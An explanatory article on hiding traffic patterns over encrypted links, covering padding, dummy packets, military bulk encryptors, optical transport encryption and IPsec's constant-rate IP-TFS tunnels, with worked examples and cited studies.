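# Hiding traffic patterns on encrypted links: padding, dummy packets and constant-rate cover traffic

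## What does an encrypted link still reveal, and what does hiding it mean?

Encryption hides the contents of messages, but an observer can still see where they go, how much data passes, when, and in packets of what size. Drawing conclusions from these patterns is called traffic analysis, and protecting a link against it is called traffic-flow confidentiality. The usual defences add meaningless data to the real traffic, or delay the real traffic, until an outsider sees much the same pattern whatever the link is carrying. Military circuits use these defences, internet standards offer them for ordinary networks, and the same methods might in principle hide the very large, regular transfers between sites that train AI models.

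### Packets, tunnels and places to listen

Networks carry data in packets, which are blocks of bytes with a header in front that holds the sender's and receiver's addresses. On most networks, each block is no more than about 1,500 bytes. A link carries packets from one point to another. Here, it usually connects two sites of one organisation, through the organisation's own fibre or a carrier's network.

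To protect such a link, the organisation sets up an encrypted tunnel between gateways at each site. The sending gateway encrypts each departing packet (the inner packet) whole, including its addresses, and places the result inside a new outer packet addressed to the other gateway, which unwraps it. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) specifies a common protocol for building these tunnels, which is part of IPsec, the internet's standard family of protocols for encrypting packets. The gateways' addresses stay readable because routers along the way need them. ESP also leaves two of its own fields readable. One is a number that identifies which set of keys and settings the receiver should use, and the other is a sequence number that goes up by one with each packet, so an observer who misses half the packets can still work out how many were sent.

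An observer here is someone who can record, and perhaps disturb, the traffic on the encrypted link but cannot decrypt it. They might have a tap on the fibre, access to a carrier's equipment, or a position at an exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another. Trammell and Kuehlewind (2019), in *The Wire Image of a Network Protocol*, use the term "wire image" for the packets an outsider sees, together with the time and place of each observation. Next to the gateway, the gaps between packets are nearly the same as when the gateway sent them, but several networks further on, queues have lengthened some gaps and shortened others.

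### What stays visible

Five things survive encryption in an ordinary tunnel:

- the endpoints, meaning the two gateways and usually the sites they belong to, though not the individual computers behind them
- the size of each packet
- the time and direction of each packet, and so the gaps between them
- the total volume over any period
- when activity starts and stops, and how long it lasts

An encrypted link still reveals packet sizes because modern ciphers barely change them. In TLS, the encryption used on websites, the encrypted data is the size of the original plus a constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). Tunnels behave in much the same way, with a few bytes' difference for alignment.

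Suppose two offices, North and South, share a tunnel that adds 60 bytes to every packet. An observer on the fibre records the following one morning.

| Time | Direction | Outer packets | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:45:08 to 09:00:00 | both | none | |
| 09:00:00 to 09:00:08 | North to South | 100,000 | 1,460 bytes |
| 09:00:00 to 09:00:08 | South to North | 50,000 | 100 bytes |
| 09:00:08 to 09:04:00 | both | none | |
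| 09:04:00 to 09:15:00 | each way | 33,000 | 260 bytes, one every 20 milliseconds |
| 09:15:00 to 09:15:08 | North to South | 100,400 | 1,460 bytes |
| 09:15:00 to 09:15:08 | South to North | 50,200 | 100 bytes |

An observer without the key can subtract the 60 bytes to find that the inner packets are 1,400 bytes one way and 40 the other. Forty bytes is the size of a bare acknowledgement in TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers. So North sent South about 136 megabytes of data at nine o'clock and nearly the same amount a quarter of an hour later, which looks like a scheduled backup. Between the two transfers, small packets ran both ways at a steady 50 per second for eleven minutes, which was almost certainly a phone call.

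Software can take such guesses much further. *GETA* (2026) classifies traffic using four numbers per packet (size, a flag for incoming, a flag for outgoing, and the gap since the last packet) and notes that all four remain available under encryption and VPNs. Razooqi and Pekar (2026), in *Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints*, measured how much of the pattern a tunnel destroys. They used about 80 hours of traffic from ten household devices, recorded simultaneously before it entered a WireGuard tunnel and, through a network tap, after. They trained a neural network only on the view from before the tunnel, then tested it on the sizes, directions and gaps of up to 50 packets from each flow as they appeared after the tunnel. It put 96.8% of flows into the right one of 14 categories, such as web, email or calls. Two features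 of the test inflate that figure: it used the same flows as the training, and the packets had already been sorted into flows, whereas a real observer sees them all mixed together in one tunnel. The result is therefore stronger evidence that encapsulation leaves the pattern nearly intact than that a real observer would reach 97% accuracy.

An observer doesn't need details of individual packets to identify what an encrypted link carries. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, streamed 100 YouTube videos 100 times each over an encrypted connection between Oregon and Montreal. They kept only the relative amount of data in each second, and their classifier still identified the right video with an accuracy above 0.99. McDonald and Bar Or studied conversations with AI chatbots, which send their answers in small pieces as they generate them. They used sizes and timing to try to identify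 questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of 28 models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms. Both experiments required the observer to collect examples of the target traffic beforehand, which is easy when the videos or chatbots are public.

### What traffic-flow confidentiality covers

The term traffic-flow confidentiality (TFC) comes from the security architecture for Open Systems Interconnection, the layered model of networking that standards bodies drew up in the 1980s. ISO (1989) published the architecture as ISO 7498-2. ITU's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), usually cited as X.800, is the technically aligned telecommunications edition, and ITU lists it as still in force. X.800 defines traffic analysis as inference from the "presence,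 absence, amount, direction and frequency" of traffic flows, and TFC as the service that protects against it.

In that vocabulary, a service is what the user gets and a mechanism is how it is provided. The main mechanism for TFC is padding in a wide sense, which means adding meaningless bytes to real packets or sending whole packets with no real data. Here, "padding" refers only to the added bytes, "dummy packets" to the packets with no real data, and "cover traffic" to both. According to ITU, padding works only if encryption protects it too, because an observer could otherwise remove it and study what is left. The protection ends at the gateways, because the receiving end has to know which packets to discard. As *TARANET* (2018) points out for padded links in general, an attacker who has broken into a node at the end of the link can therefore see the real pattern.

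Sources disagree somewhat about whether TFC includes hiding who is talking to whom. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, counts the identities and locations of the endpoints among the things traffic analysis exploits, and defines "full" TFC as concealing all traffic characteristics. He also says that a point-to-point link can have full TFC if the equipment encrypts everything and fills every gap with random data, so that a wiretapper sees an unbroken encrypted stream. But a wiretapper can often find out where the two ends of such a link are, so the example doesn't quite fit a strict reading of the definition.

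The engineering standards use a narrower definition. Kent describes ESP's TFC as limited, and as generally effective if the tunnel conceals the ultimate source and destination, for instance by running between gateways, and carries enough traffic, real or dummy, to mask any one user's share. *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, Hopps's 2023 standard for constant-rate IPsec tunnels, defines TFC as hiding the size and frequency of traffic. Under that definition, the tunnel conceals which computers in North and South are communicating, but anyone on the path can still see that the two gateways are. Hiding that too is a separate problem that requires other tools, such as onion routing, which passes messages through a chain of relays so that no single relay can identify both ends. Sabzi and colleagues likewise exclude threats from visible IP addresses from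 their system's goals.

### The ideal: a record independent of the traffic

How much hiding is enough? Sabzi and colleagues put the aim in a few words: change packet sizes and timing until the resulting shape is independent of the secrets. The word "independent" has an exact meaning here. Let $X$ be the real traffic, with all its sizes, times and silences, and let $Y$ be everything the observer records. The link hides its traffic perfectly if

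$$P(Y=y \mid X=x) = P(Y=y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Each possible record had the same probability whatever the offices were doing. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance of a phone call at ten past nine before seeing the recording therefore still thinks 30% afterwards. They may well be right about the call because of gossip or yesterday's habits, but the recording has not helped them.

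The same condition in information theory is that the mutual information is zero:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = 0.$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the link is idle half the time and busy half the time, and the observer can always tell which, each look reveals one bit. By the data processing inequality, anything that affects the observer's record $Y$ only through the traffic leaks no more than the traffic itself does. So if $Y$ is independent of the traffic, it is also independent of the videos, phone calls or business decisions behind the traffic, and there is no need to list those secrets in advance.

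A link that sends packets of one size at fixed times meets this condition. Suppose North's gateway sends one 1,500-byte packet every 60 microseconds, which comes to 200 megabits per second. The gateway fills each packet with whatever real data is waiting, splitting or combining inner packets to fit, and makes up the rest with padding. If nothing is waiting, it sends a dummy. South does the same. The backup and the phone call both fit within this rate. The observer's record is then always the same $y$, whatever the real traffic, and a quantity that never varies is independent of everything. The observer still learns that North cannot be sending South more than 200 megabits per second, or 2.16 terabytes a day.

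The argument holds only if encryption makes dummies look like real packets, nobody adjusts the rate or switches the tunnel on and off to suit the traffic, and the gateway sends packets on schedule however busy it is. Any schedule would work, even an irregular one, provided that the gateway fixes it without looking at the traffic. A constant rate is the simplest such schedule, and Kent calls it the most secure approach but doubts that it is practical in many settings.

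Suppose the gateways pad every packet to 1,500 bytes and do nothing else. The 1,460-byte and 260-byte packets now look alike, but the burst of 100,000 packets still comes every 15 minutes, and the call still sends 50 packets per second each way. *A Web Traffic Analysis Attack Using Only Timing Information* (2014) describes an attack that used only the times of packets leaving the user and identified web pages with an average success rate above 90%. Because the attack ignores packet sizes, padding does not stop it.

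Delay alone does no better. If the gateway holds packets back and releases them at regular moments, the observer loses the fine timing but still sees the packet sizes, the number of packets released each time, and the moments when there was nothing to release. The timing attack kept a high success rate even when the time slots were fairly long. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) notes a further weakness of random delays, which is that an observer who sees the same event many times can average the randomness away. North's backup runs 96 times a day. If the gateway shifts each start by a random amount with a standard deviation of one second, and the shifts are independent, the average over one day reveals the schedule to within about a tenth of a second.

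Even with fixed sizes and fixed slots, a link needs dummy packets to hide its traffic pattern, because an empty slot shows that there was nothing to send. IEEE 802.1's *MAC Privacy protection*, a 2019 proposal for Ethernet, describes a range of compromises, from sending fixed-size frames at fixed intervals to only rounding frame sizes up. Rounding may conceal the length of a particular field, but it leaves the level of traffic visible.

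Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove a general result about such compromises. Take two activities, equally likely, whose traffic differs on average by $\Delta$ in some statistic, such as a suitably scaled count of bytes. Let $C$ bound the average distortion between the original packets and what appears on the wire, let $L$ be the most the statistic can change per unit of distortion, and let $\rho$ be the share of the difference that survives the observer's measurement. If $C < \Delta/2L$, then

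$$I \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{2}\right)^2 > 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the activity and the record. With $\Delta = 0.8$, $C = 0.1$ and $L = \rho = 1$, the record gives away at least 0.065 bits per observation window. The title promises more than the theorem delivers, though. Leakage is inevitable only for a system that keeps its traffic close to the original for the sake of efficiency. A constant-rate link that sends 200 megabits per second of dummies through an idle night is nowhere near the original, and the theorem does not apply to it.

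### Observers who interfere

The observer described so far only listens. ITU distinguishes passive threats, which disclose information without changing the state of the system, from active threats, which deliberately change it. Kent warns that encryption alone generally defends only against passive attackers, so gateways normally protect packet contents with an integrity check, which altered or forged packets fail.

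No such check exists for timing. Trammell and Kuehlewind explain that integrity protection covers the bits inside a packet, while networks routinely delay, reorder and lose packets. An active observer on the path can test a guess about the traffic by doing the same on purpose and watching the reaction. On the ordinary tunnel between North and South, dropping one packet in a hundred during the nine o'clock burst would make the sending computer retransmit and slow down, as TCP does, while the phone call would probably carry on at 50 packets per second.

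A strictly constant-rate tunnel gives no such answer. The computers inside still notice the loss and resend, but their retransmissions travel in slots that the gateway would have filled anyway. Perfect hiding against an active observer therefore asks for a little more than before. For every pattern of interference $a$,

$$P(Y=y \mid X=x, a) = P(Y=y \mid a),$$

so that the record may depend on what the observer did but not on what the offices were sending.

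This allows a tunnel to slow down when the network is congested. Hopps permits such a tunnel and concedes that observers can see its rate change. He argues that the changes do no harm as long as they are caused by congestion outside the tunnel and not by the traffic inside it. An observer who drops packets can force the tunnel to slow down, but learns only that it responds to loss. The argument fails if the inner traffic affects the congestion in a predictable way. For that case, Hopps advises considering a fixed-rate mode, which he permits only where the user controls the whole path.

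## How do military and optical circuits send an unbroken encrypted stream?

Military teleprinter circuits hid their traffic patterns long before packet networks existed, more or less as a by-product of how their ciphers worked. A synchronous circuit sends one bit at every clock tick, whether or not anyone has a message to send. If the cipher keeps pace and encrypts the idle bits too, the line carries one continuous encrypted stream. This is called bulk link encryption, and optical circuits can now do it more than a billion times faster.

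### A key stream that never stops

Gilbert Vernam, a young engineer at AT&T, devised the basic method in 1917. As Klein (2003), in *Securing Record Communications*, explains in a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Vernam ran two punched paper tapes through a reader together. One held the message in five-bit characters, and the other held the key. For each pair of bits, the machine sent a 0 if they matched and a 1 if they differed:

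$$c_i = m_i \oplus k_i,$$

where $m_i$ is a bit of the message, $k_i$ a bit of the key and $c_i$ the bit on the line. Combining $c_i$ with the same key bit again gives back $m_i$. Later machines replaced the key tape with an electronic generator that turns a short secret key into an endless stream of key bits. On a synchronous circuit from North to South, it works like this:

1. North's clock ticks, and the encryptor takes the next bit from the terminal. A terminal with nothing to send supplies a fixed idle pattern, such as a run of 1s.
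2. The key generator produces the next key bit.
3. The encryptor combines the two bits and transmits the result.
4. South's generator, which has the same key and started from the same point, produces the same key bit and recovers North's bit.
5. South's terminal recognises the idle pattern and prints nothing.

Suppose the observer records the five bits 10010. In the international teleprinter code, the letter A is 11000, so North may have sent an A while the key was 01010. But if the key was 01101, North sent 11111, which means that the line was idle. The observer has no way to choose between them, because both keys were equally likely. More generally, for $n$ bits of truly random key,

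$$P(C=c \mid M=m) = P(K = c \oplus m) = 2^{-n}$$

for every message $m$, including one that consists entirely of idle time. This is the independence condition for perfect hiding, and a one-time key tape meets it exactly. A key generator meets it only in practice, because its output isn't truly random. The hiding then lasts for as long as nobody can tell the output from random bits.

The circuit doesn't send data in packets, so it needs no dummy packets. It must encrypt the idle pattern and remove anything else on the line that marks where messages begin. Ordinary teleprinters put a start signal and a stop signal around each character and sent characters only when someone typed them. If an encryptor had scrambled only the five bits between those signals and left the signals themselves unchanged, an observer could have seen every pause in the typing.

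### Staying in step

The two ends must agree on the key, the timing of each bit, and their position in the key stream. If South falls one place out of step, it decrypts each bit with the wrong part of the key and gets $m_i \oplus k_i \oplus k_{i+1}$, which is as random as the stream on the line. South then prints garbage until someone realigns the machines. By contrast, noise that flips one bit on the line damages only that bit of the message.

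Slips were a problem on long-distance radio circuits, where the delay along the path could change abruptly. According to Klein, the receiving operator of a 5-UCO, a British one-time-tape machine, corrected a slip by moving the key tape forwards or backwards, one character or one bit at a time, until readable text came out. The KW-26, NSA's electronic replacement for the 5-UCO, at first had no equivalent, so the operator had to coordinate a restart with the sending station. NSA later added a box that delayed the incoming signal by up to 21 bits. The operator started at 11 to leave room to search in both directions, and this restored the link about 90% of the time. The stations still had to resend any garbled text, but they did so inside the encrypted stream, where an observer couldn't see it.

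Some later machines could also regain synchronization without an operator. Crypto Museum's *WALBURN*, an account of the cipher in a family of American bulk encryptors, lists two modes. In one, the generator runs on its own, as described above. In the other, it computes each key bit from the preceding encrypted bits, so the receiver gets back in sync once enough correct encrypted bits have arrived. However, each error on the line also garbles some of the bits that follow it.

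An observer can see a circuit stop and restart, and can cause this by briefly cutting the signal. The interruption reveals nothing about the traffic as long as both ends respond the same way whether they are busy or idle. Key changes also interrupt the circuit. According to jproc.ca's *WALBURN Family*, operators of the KG-95 encryptor had to start a key change from one end of the link every 24 hours, which took the circuit down for about half a second with traditional keys and 30 seconds with remotely supplied ones. An operator who waited for a quiet moment each day would have revealed when the link was quiet. Changing keys at a fixed time of day avoids this.

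### From teleprinters to trunk lines

Klein credits one-time-tape systems such as the 5-UCO with traffic-flow security, the military name for traffic-flow confidentiality. The 5-UCO was fully synchronous, so relay stations could regenerate its signal along a chain of radio links. But it used key continuously, even when nobody was sending anything. A circuit running at 60 words per minute uses six characters of key per second. At ten characters per inch, that is about 1.3 kilometres of secret tape per day in each direction. People had to produce, check, deliver, account for and destroy all of it. The US intelligence community therefore kept such machines for its most sensitive traffic.

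NSA required the KW-26 to keep Vernam's way of combining bits and the 5-UCO's traffic-flow security, but to use a key generator that needed one punched card per day instead of huge quantities of tape. The machine cut the card when the operator opened the door, so nobody could reuse it. NSA tested an experimental model on a looped overseas circuit in 1954 and placed a first production order for 1,500 in 1957. Later orders brought in more than 14,000 for users including the armed services, the State Department and the CIA. NSA used them to hide the content and flow of traffic between its analysts and its listening sites, and began to retire them in the mid-1980s.

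The KG series used the same approach on trunk lines, which combine many calls and data channels into one stream. Philips took part in a NATO project for a trunk encryptor in the mid-1970s but, according to Crypto Museum, withdrew its own design in return for a share in producing the American KG-81. Philips built KG-81s for the European market from 1982.

| Equipment | Period | Speed | Typical use |
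|---|---|---|---|
| 5-UCO | in use after the Second World War | teleprinter | the most sensitive US intelligence traffic |
| KW-26 | ordered from 1957, retired from the mid-1980s | up to 100 words per minute | teleprinter circuits between fixed stations and ships |
| KG-81 | built in Europe from 1982 | 9.6 kb/s to 20 Mb/s | trunks between military switching centres |
| KG-94 and KG-194 | same family as the KG-81 | 9.6 kb/s to 13 Mb/s | microwave, landline and satellite trunks |
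| KG-95 | same family as the KG-81 | 10 to 50 Mb/s, or fixed at 44.7 Mb/s | video, data links and missile test ranges |

Public information about the KG devices comes largely from old unclassified documents and a former Philips cryptographer, and it covers their speeds and interfaces more fully than their protection against traffic analysis. But that protection follows from their design. The devices used stream ciphers on synchronous lines, so an encrypted trunk carried the same number of bits per second at all hours. A T-1 line, a standard American trunk, carries up to 24 phone calls at 1.544 megabits per second. If the encryptor covers the whole line, an observer can't tell whether it is carrying 24 calls or none, or see the signalling that sets calls up.

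This protection cost almost nothing in bandwidth. The organisation had already reserved the circuit's full capacity, and an idle circuit sent filler anyway.

### Where this fits in transmission security

Klein's glossary divides communications security into four parts: ciphers, transmission security, control of stray emissions, and physical protection of equipment and keys. Transmission security, or TRANSEC, protects the signal against interception, analysis and jamming. On a cable, this involves little more than keeping the encrypted stream unbroken, since the observer already knows where the cable is.

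A radio or satellite signal can also reveal that a station exists and roughly where it is. Spread-spectrum radios use a secret code to spread a signal over a much wider band than it needs, so that it is hard to distinguish from background noise. Frequency-hopping radios change channel many times a second in a secret order, which makes them harder to follow or jam. In satellite networks where terminals take turns on a shared channel, each terminal can transmit in all of its time slots, sending filler when it has no data. The network also has to encrypt the messages that assign the slots, because a terminal that suddenly requests more slots is probably about to send something.

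Manufacturers use "TRANSEC" loosely. A product that "supports TRANSEC" may send at a constant rate or only hide some addresses, so buyers need to check which it does.

### What packet encryptors gave up

A bulk encryptor protects a single line. Where that line meets a switch, another encryptor has to decrypt the whole stream so the switch can route each call or message. A network with many switches therefore needs a pair of encryptors for each line, and exposes its traffic inside each switch. Packet encryptors avoid both problems by leaving an outer address readable, so a packet can cross a shared network without anyone decrypting it on the way. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes the TACLANE series of encryptors for the US government, starts its product timeline in 2000.

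In normal operation, though, packet encryptors send only when there is data. Senetas, an Australian maker of encryptors, compares Ethernet with SONET, the American standard for synchronous optical circuits that preceded today's. SONET sends a frame of fixed size every 125 microseconds, so an observer of an encrypted SONET line always sees it full. Ethernet sends frames of varying size at irregular times. An Ethernet fibre stays lit between frames because the transmitter fills the gaps with idle symbols. But MACsec, the standard encryption for Ethernet, covers only the frames. The idle symbols are public and easy to recognise, so anyone who taps the fibre can measure the length of each frame and gap.

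An organisation can lose its traffic-flow security by upgrading its encryptors. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) Encryptor* describes a device that encrypts 10 gigabits per second in each direction and is meant to replace older SONET and link encryptors. The listed features don't include traffic-flow security. Unless the device has an unlisted constant-rate mode, an organisation that switched to it would get a faster link, but observers could now see when the link was busy.

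The term "traffic flow security" can mean less than an unbroken stream. Viasat's KG-142 is an Ethernet encryptor that NSA has certified for top-secret data. It handles 100 gigabits per second each way, which Viasat adds up to 200. The 2017 data sheet *KG-142* states that the device's tunnel mode "adds Traffic Flow Security (TRANSEC)" to MACsec by protecting the headers of the user's network. Much like the ordinary tunnel between North and South, this hides which computers are communicating, but not the sizes and times of their frames.

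The data sheet also mentions "Enhanced Traffic Flow Security (E-TFS)" as an upgrade that would soon be available. Viasat's current product page, *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)*, still describes the device as upgradeable to it. Neither explains what the upgrade does. The best public clue is Fedyk's (2019) *Ethernet - Traffic Flow Security*, which uses the same abbreviation, though its E stands for Ethernet. Fedyk proposes that encryptors fill outer frames of one size, which they can send at a fixed rate, like the constant-rate tunnel between North and South.

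The two versions of E-TFS are probably the same or closely related. *Frame Format for IEEE 802.1AEdk MACsec Privacy* (Fedyk, 2019) describes the older format from the Ethernet Security Specification, which already has room for several user frames and padding in one outer frame. The same specification defines the KG-142's tunnel mode. If the two versions are the same or closely related, a KG-142 with the upgrade could hide activity as a KG-81 did, at 5,000 times the speed. The public documents don't confirm this or show how many users have the upgrade or switch it on.

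Senetas is more explicit about its constant-rate mode, which works on Ethernet links of up to 10 gigabits per second. In one sample configuration, the encryptor sends 49,019.6 frames of 1,000 bytes per second. This takes up 400 megabits per second, or 40% of a gigabit port, including the 20 bytes of preamble and gap that Ethernet adds to each frame. The mode works only between pairs of encryptors. Senetas also recommends leaving some of the port's capacity free for management and key-update messages, which travel outside the regular stream and may therefore be visible. IP-TFS applies the same idea to IP packets, and the IEEE has standardised an Ethernet version called a "privacy channel".

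Encryption hardware is still getting faster. ASDNews' *GDMS Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet* (May 2022) reported an NSA contract for encryption modules that handle up to 400 gigabits per second, with two modules to a chassis. A link of many terabits per second would still need several chassis.

Most of the organisations that wanted constant-rate Ethernet already had circuits. In a 2022 overview, IEEE 802.1 describes these organisations as facing highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources, and says they generally use fixed links whose full bandwidth is always available to them. Filling the spare capacity on such a link takes no bandwidth from other users. It may then be simpler to encrypt the circuit beneath the Ethernet layer.

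### The civilian equivalent: optical transport

Carriers send most long-distance traffic through the optical transport network (OTN), the international successor to SONET. The ITU-T technical paper *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) confirms that OTN, like SONET, sends fixed-length frames with no gaps between them. At the standard rate for carrying 100-gigabit Ethernet, equipment sends a 16,320-byte frame every 1.168 microseconds. The line runs at 111.8 gigabits per second, to within 20 parts per million, however much real data it carries.

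Each frame has 15,232 bytes for the customer's data, 64 bytes of headers and 1,024 bytes of error correction. When the customer has nothing to send, filler occupies the customer's part of the frame. Equipment that packs each customer packet separately puts idle frames between the packets. Other equipment carries the whole Ethernet signal as a constant-rate stream, including Ethernet's own idle symbols. A coherent transceiver, which encodes data in both the strength and the phase of the light, then sends the frames without a break.

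An unbroken stream hides traffic patterns only if the encryption covers the filler as well as the data. OTN scrambles its frames so that the bits look fairly random and the receiver can keep time, but the scrambling pattern is public, so an observer with suitable equipment can undo it and find the idle frames. Encrypting the packets before they enter the optical network doesn't solve this. If North uses IPsec or MACsec and the carrier's optical line has no encryption of its own, the observer can still strip away the optical frames and see the encrypted packets and the gaps between them.

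ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes FlexOsec, an optional encryption scheme for optical lines of 100 gigabits per second and above. It encrypts the whole payload area, including filler, with 256-bit AES, so the encrypted stream continues even when there is no data to send. ITU-T presents this as protection for confidentiality and integrity and makes no claim about traffic analysis. But if every frame has the same length, leaves on schedule and has an encrypted payload, an observer can't tell idle frames from full ones.

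AES in this mode outputs exactly as many bytes as it takes in, so the payload doesn't grow. The scheme also needs space for an authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect tampering, and a way for the two ends to agree on keys. FlexOsec has header space for its security functions. For earlier OTN systems, Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* describes putting the tag in reserved header bytes. This takes no extra bandwidth, but ITU-T's rules forbid manufacturers from using reserved bytes for proprietary purposes. *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* notes that the OTN standard of its time also had no header bytes for synchronising keys.

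Loprieno, Codella and Giacometti, in *Implementing GMP-Sec Using Stuffing Bytes to Provide Security over 400ZR*, propose another place for the security data on 400ZR, a common type of 400-gigabit coherent link. They would put it in stuffing bits that the link already carries, which have a fixed pattern and hold no customer data. They point out that some alternatives add bytes and raise the line rate, while others overwrite header bytes that network managers may need. Optical encryption can therefore hide activity without using extra bandwidth, but whether it does depends on the equipment.

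Where the encrypted section ends also affects who can see the idle frames. FlexOsec protects the line between two pieces of optical equipment, and devices along the way that only regenerate the signal can pass it on without decrypting it. But if the carrier runs the equipment at the ends, it can see the idle frames there. An organisation that doesn't trust its carrier can encrypt the payload before handing it over. In OTN, that payload can stay encrypted from end to end as it passes through the carrier's switches.

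### What the headers still show

FlexOsec leaves the frame headers unencrypted because optical equipment needs them to find each frame, check the connection and unpack the payload.

| Header field | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|
| Trail trace identifier | the source and destination of the connection |
| Payload type | what sort of signal the frames carry |
| Multiplex structure identifier | which parts of the line's capacity have been assigned |
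| Justification control | how the customer signal's rate compares with the line's |
| Status | faults and maintenance on the connection |

Most of these describe the circuit's configuration, which stays the same whether the circuit is busy or idle. Justification control can include a count of how much of each frame holds the customer's signal, but for a constant-rate signal that count depends only on the two clocks. In ITU-T's example, a 1-gigabit Fibre Channel signal, a type used to connect storage systems, is carried on a slower OTN line, and the count alternates between 13,062 and 13,063 of the 15,232 bytes. An observer who can read the count may well recognise Fibre Channel from it, but it is the same whether the storage system is copying a database or doing nothing.

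Changes to the circuit reveal more. If a connection fails or an operator locks a port, the equipment replaces the normal signal with a recognisable maintenance pattern. ITU-T also describes a way to change the capacity of some packet connections without interrupting them. If North's operator used it to add capacity before each nightly backup and remove it afterwards, anyone who could read the capacity assignments could work out when the backups run, however well the payload was encrypted.

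## How do padding, dummy packets and constant-rate tunnels work on packet networks?

An optical circuit sends filler when it has no data, so encrypting the whole stream hides its idle periods. A packet network sends nothing between packets, so a gateway must generate filler itself to hide the gaps. IPsec has supported the necessary padding and dummy packets since 2005. In 2023 the IETF, which sets internet standards, published a complete design for a constant-rate tunnel, and the IEEE published one for Ethernet.

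### Padding and dummy packets in ESP

Kent's ESP standard, RFC 4303, gives each packet an ordinary padding field of 0 to 255 bytes, the range that the one-byte length field after it can record. The padding rounds the data up to a whole number of blocks for ciphers that work on fixed-size blocks, and it makes the encrypted part end on a four-byte boundary. Kent considers the field too small to hide traffic and advises against using it for that purpose.

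Instead, he added a separate field for TFC padding between the user's data and the ordinary padding. It has no 255-byte limit and no length field. The receiving gateway finds where the padding starts by reading the length in the inner packet's header, then discards everything after that packet. A gateway can therefore add TFC padding only if the data it protects includes its own length. Tunnelled data always does, because it is a complete IP packet. ESP also has a transport mode, which protects a message between two computers without wrapping a whole packet. In that mode, TFC padding works with UDP, whose header includes a length, but not with TCP, whose header doesn't. The two ends must also agree to use TFC padding in advance, since older receivers may not be able to remove it.

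In the phone call between North and South, each inner packet is 200 bytes long, or 260 with the tunnel's overhead. Ordinary padding could raise that to about 515 bytes at most, so North's gateway has to add 1,240 bytes of TFC padding to bring the packet to 1,500 bytes.

Dummy packets fill the silences. Near the end of every ESP packet is a field called Next Header, which holds a number for the type of data inside, such as 4 for an IPv4 packet or 41 for IPv6. The number 59 means "no next header", and Kent assigns it to dummies. When a packet reaches South, the gateway does the following:

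1. It checks the packet's integrity and decrypts it.
2. It counts back from the end to find the Next Header field and the length of the ordinary padding.
3. If the Next Header is 59, it discards the packet without reporting an error.
4. Otherwise, it reads the length of the inner packet, forwards that many bytes and drops any TFC padding.

An observer can't tell which packets South discards, because the Next Header field is encrypted. A dummy must also have all the other fields of an ESP packet, including the next sequence number and an integrity check if the tunnel uses one, but its data can be random bytes.

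Kent leaves open when to send dummy packets. Every gateway that follows the standard must be able to produce and discard them, but none has to send any, so two compliant gateways can leave their traffic pattern exposed. He recommends that manufacturers let administrators turn the feature on for each tunnel and choose, for example, between dummies of fixed and random length. He also suggests that a gateway could send dummies at random intervals, shape the real traffic to a chosen distribution and make up the difference with dummies, or keep the total rate constant. If all the packets are also the same size, constant-rate traffic looks to an observer much like a circuit behind a bulk encryptor.

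His doubts about constant rates concern sites with many tunnels. If ten tunnels share a 1-gigabit line, each can have only 100 megabits per second, even when the other nine carry only dummy packets. The site then loses the main advantage of a packet network, that busy users can use capacity that idle users don't need.

North and South have only one tunnel, so they could build a constant-rate link from these parts alone. North's gateway would pad every packet to 1,500 bytes and keep to its schedule of one every 60 microseconds, or 16,667 per second. But ESP puts each inner packet in its own outer packet, so one of South's 40-byte acknowledgements would take up as much of the link as 1,400 bytes of backup data.

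### Filling every packet

Hopps, in *RFC 9347*, keeps ESP's encryption but ends this one-to-one pairing. An IP-TFS gateway treats the waiting inner packets as one long queue of bytes and cuts it into pieces that fill the outer packets. It works as follows:

1. The administrator sets the bandwidth for one direction. The other direction has its own settings.
2. The administrator also sets the size of the outer packets, or lets the gateway find the largest size that the path can carry by sending test packets.
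3. The gateway divides the bandwidth by the packet size to get the number of packets to send per second.
4. When a packet is due, the gateway takes bytes from the queue until the packet is full. If an inner packet doesn't fit, the rest of it goes into the next outer packet.
5. If the queue runs out first, the gateway fills the remaining space with padding.
6. It adds a short header, encrypts the result and sends it.

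The header takes up four bytes. Two of them hold BlockOffset, the number of bytes from the start of the data to the start of the next new inner packet.

The inner packets need no added labels, because every IP packet begins with four bits that give its version (4 or 6), and its header includes its length. IP-TFS marks padding with 0 in the same position, and padding always runs to the end of the outer packet. The receiving gateway reads the four bits to tell whether a packet or padding follows. If it is a packet, the gateway uses the length in the header to extract it, then repeats the process on the bytes that follow.

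Hopps gives an example with five inner packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes. Each outer packet has room for 1,404 bytes, of which the header takes 4.

| Outer packet | What its 1,400 bytes of data hold | BlockOffset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 750-byte packet, then 650 bytes of the second | 0 |
| 2 | the last 100 bytes of the second packet, the 60-byte and 240-byte packets, then 1,000 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet | 100 |
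| 3 | 1,400 more bytes of the 3,000-byte packet | 2,000 |
| 4 | the last 600 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet, then 800 bytes of padding | 600 |

The third offset is larger than the outer packet that carries it, because 2,000 bytes of the 3,000-byte packet are still to come, 1,400 in the third outer packet and 600 in the fourth. The fourth offset points to padding because no other packet was waiting. With ESP's older padding, the same five packets would need seven outer packets of this size, including three for the 3,000-byte packet.

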